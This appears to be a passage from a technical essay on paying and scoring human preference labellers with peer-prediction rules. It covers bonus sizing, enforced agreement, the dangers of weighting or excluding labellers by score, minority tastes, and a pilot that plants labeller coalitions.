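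The cost of a fixed bonus depends on a simple condition. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, a 2026 paper about paying reviewers, writes it as

$$B\,\Delta p \ge \kappa$$

where $B$ is the bonus, $\Delta p$ is how much effort raises the chance of winning it, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the effort. Suppose labellers in the 0.7/0.3 example each judge 50 comparisons and receive a bonus if their cross-item score exceeds 0.127. A quarter of honest labellers will pass, along with about 4% of random clickers. Reading 50 comparisons costs $5 of effort, so the bonus has to be about $23.40, which works out at $5.85 per honest labeller. Proportional pay that never goes below zero would average about $37.

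The drawback is that three quarters of the honest labellers get no bonus. More accurate scores would make the bonus fairer and smaller. Xu and colleagues analyse a two-person contest in which the prize needed to motivate a given effort is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, unless the prize is already so small that it barely compensates for the effort.

A pass mark can also remove the incentive to be honest. Most peer-prediction rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, but a labeller facing a pass mark cares about her chance of clearing it. If the buyer scores Ana against Ben over the same comparisons and averages over all possible penalties, Ana gets exactly zero by always answering A. An honest labeller averages 0.08, but has about a one in eight chance of scoring below zero after 50 comparisons. A buyer who drops everyone with a negative score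 would lose some honest labellers and keep everyone who always answers A.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of clearing any pass mark. One general method turns each score into a lottery. It converts a score between −1 and 1 into a probability between 0 and 1 that the labeller wins a prize rather than nothing. In the example, honest labellers would win 54% of the time and idle ones 50%, so with one lottery for all 50 comparisons, the prize would have to be $125 for the difference to cover the effort. Holding many small lotteries, each based on a few comparisons, reduces the role of luck.

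For forms with two answers, they propose a better rule called enforced agreement:

1. The buyer decides how many A's each labeller should have, such as 50 out of 100 when the software shuffles the responses.
2. If Ana submits 60 A's, the buyer changes ten of them to B at random for scoring purposes.
3. Ana earns a point for each of the adjusted labels that matches Ben's.

Under this rule, always answering A matches half the time, no better than guessing. In simulations with 50 labellers and 50 tasks each, combining the rule with a fixed bonus was the cheapest way to motivate effort. The rule doesn't help against a shared cue, because the cue already points to A about half the time and so needs few changes.

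### Using scores to weight labels or drop labellers

If a buyer uses scores only to set pay, an inaccurate score leads to the wrong payment but doesn't change the existing labels. Using scores to weight or exclude labels carries the error into the reward model.

Suppose 40% of a large pool follows a private cue unrelated to quality and everyone else reads honestly. In the 0.7/0.3 example, coalition members average 0.20 under the cross-item score and honest labellers 0.048. On a comparison where the cue favours each response equally often, the results are:

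| What the buyer does | Coalition's share of the total weight | Share choosing the better response | Fitted reward-model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all labels equally | 40% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Weights each labeller by her average score | 74% | 55% | 0.21 |
| Drops the lower-scoring half of the pool | 80% | 54% | 0.16 |

Using only the honest labels would give a gap of 0.85. The buyer would do better to ignore the scores. Excluding people also removes the honest labels that the buyer might have used to detect the coalition. If the bad labellers clicked at random instead, their scores would average zero and weighting would reduce their influence, given enough labels per person.

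*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that weighting methods like Dawid–Skene fail to identify the most accurate worker when workers are strategic. Total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the weights never improve. Under the paper's own reweighting scheme, total error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the error per round shrinks.

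Hao and Duan's scheme works because the platform later learns which reports were right. A navigation company, for example, can check workers' reports of congestion against road sensors. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check, and no sensor can measure which of two poems is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a partial substitute. It shows people responses from two models, one known to be stronger, and gives more weight to people who prefer the stronger model's responses. Like gold items, this tests labels against something other than other labels, but a chatbot answering in a person's place might also pass.

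### When honest labellers have different tastes

A low score may mean only that a labeller has unusual values. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) describes the standard setting for peer prediction as one where participants share a common belief. People with different values may not share one. A labeller who likes blunt answers may expect many others to like them too, while most of the pool thinks such people are rare.

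Suppose 80% of a pool usually likes warm responses and chooses them over concise ones 80% of the time. The other 20% chooses the warm response only 30% of the time. Everyone is honest, and the software shuffles the responses. Under a cross-item score with random peers, the averages are:

- 0.12 for an honest labeller from the larger group
- −0.08 for an honest labeller from the smaller group
- 0.20 for anyone who always picks the warm response

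An honest labeller in the smaller group scores lower than someone who clicks at random, and both groups earn more by exaggerating the popular taste. If the buyer drops everyone with a negative average score, warm responses win 80% of these comparisons instead of 70%. The reward model's gap between warm responses and the alternatives rises from 0.85 to 1.39, so the trained model learns a stronger preference for warmth than the original pool had.

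Excluding labellers can change the results even when it isn't based on peer scores, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that the way a buyer collects feedback determines which preferences the data contain.

One reply is that BTS can pay more for a minority answer than for the majority answer when the minority answer is more common than people forecast. Suppose the larger group forecasts that 20% will choose the concise response and the smaller group forecasts 45%. The predicted share is 23.5% and the actual share is 30%, so concise answers get a surprise score of +0.24 and warm answers get −0.06.

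This protection depends on other people's forecasts being accurate. If everyone overestimates the smaller group and forecasts 40%, concise answers score −0.29. If everyone knows the true split, both answers score zero, which doesn't punish the minority but gives nobody a reason to read the responses. Without a common prior, BTS also no longer guarantees that honesty is a labeller's best choice.

If the buyer scored people only against peers who share their tastes, a coalition that favours one company's products would look like such a group, and its members would score one another. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) proposes two rules for crowds in which both the types of people and their proportions are unknown. But those types differ in the information they have about something like tomorrow's weather, whereas a labeller who prefers concise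 answers isn't missing any information.

For these reasons, a low peer score should prompt a closer look, not automatic dismissal. Repeated comparisons are fairer to labellers with minority tastes because they test each labeller against herself. Gold items are also fair if they test something with a settled answer, such as whether a citation exists. A labeller who fails both checks is probably careless, whatever her tastes. If she passes both but has a low peer score, she may be an honest dissenter or a member of a small coalition, and the buyer would need other evidence to tell which.

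### A pilot with planted coalitions

A buyer can run the first stage of a pilot without hiring anyone, by taking stored labels, replacing some with answers that follow a cue, and rescoring the pool. Stored labels are enough for this stage because labellers planted in the pool would follow instructions whatever they earned. Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulation is a good model, since it varies the number of dishonest people and measures how much one more would gain by joining them.

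The planted coalitions should include some that theory predicts will lose and some that it predicts will win. The break-even size was 28 people out of 100 in Han and Tao's example, and about 14% of a labeller's peers for a perfectly shared cue under a cross-item score. For pools of 20 in the 0.7/0.3 example, the predicted averages are:

| Planted coalition | Coalition members | Honest labellers |
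|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 6 of 20, with the buyer conditioning on the cue | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row applies only if the buyer knows the cue, so the pilot needs both known and hidden cues. The known cue could be length, which the scoring team records and adjusts for. A colleague outside that team could choose a rule for the hidden cue, such as picking the response whose third word comes first in the alphabet. The colleague should reveal the rule only after the team has named its suspects.

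The live stage can follow the trial design in the previous section, in which some pools are paid a flat rate and others by score, with the same average pay and planted coalitions in both. Without the flat-rate pools, the buyer couldn't tell whether labellers copied the cue because it raised their pay or would have done so anyway. A hidden rule can spread only if the planted labellers pass it on, so the buyer should also decide whether to provide a chat channel.

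The pilot has to last long enough for labellers to learn what pays. At three minutes each, 310 comparisons take more than 15 hours. Shorter trials call for caution because *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that learners aren't guaranteed to settle on honesty, even if they end up doing about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The buyer should therefore compare the last quarter of the work with the first.

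The buyer should write down the standards for success before collecting any labels. Reasonable ones would be:

- Planted labellers earn less than honest ones in the same pool, at both coalition sizes and with both cues. A rule that passes only with the known cue protects the buyer only against cues they have thought of.
- In the last quarter of the work, labellers without instructions follow the visible cue no more often than those on flat pay.
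- A reward model trained on the labels from the scored pools picks the right response more often than one trained on the flat-rate labels. The test should use comparisons with settled answers, half of which go against the cue, and the improvement should be worth the extra cost.
- Honest labellers with minority tastes fall below any proposed cut-off no more often than others. To check this, the buyer can ask about tastes beforehand, in a survey that doesn't affect pay.

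Higher agreement among labellers and a higher average score shouldn't count as success, because a shared cue also produces both. The buyer should leave the planted labels out of the training data for any model that goes into use, and reimburse honest labellers for any pay they lost because of the planted coalition.
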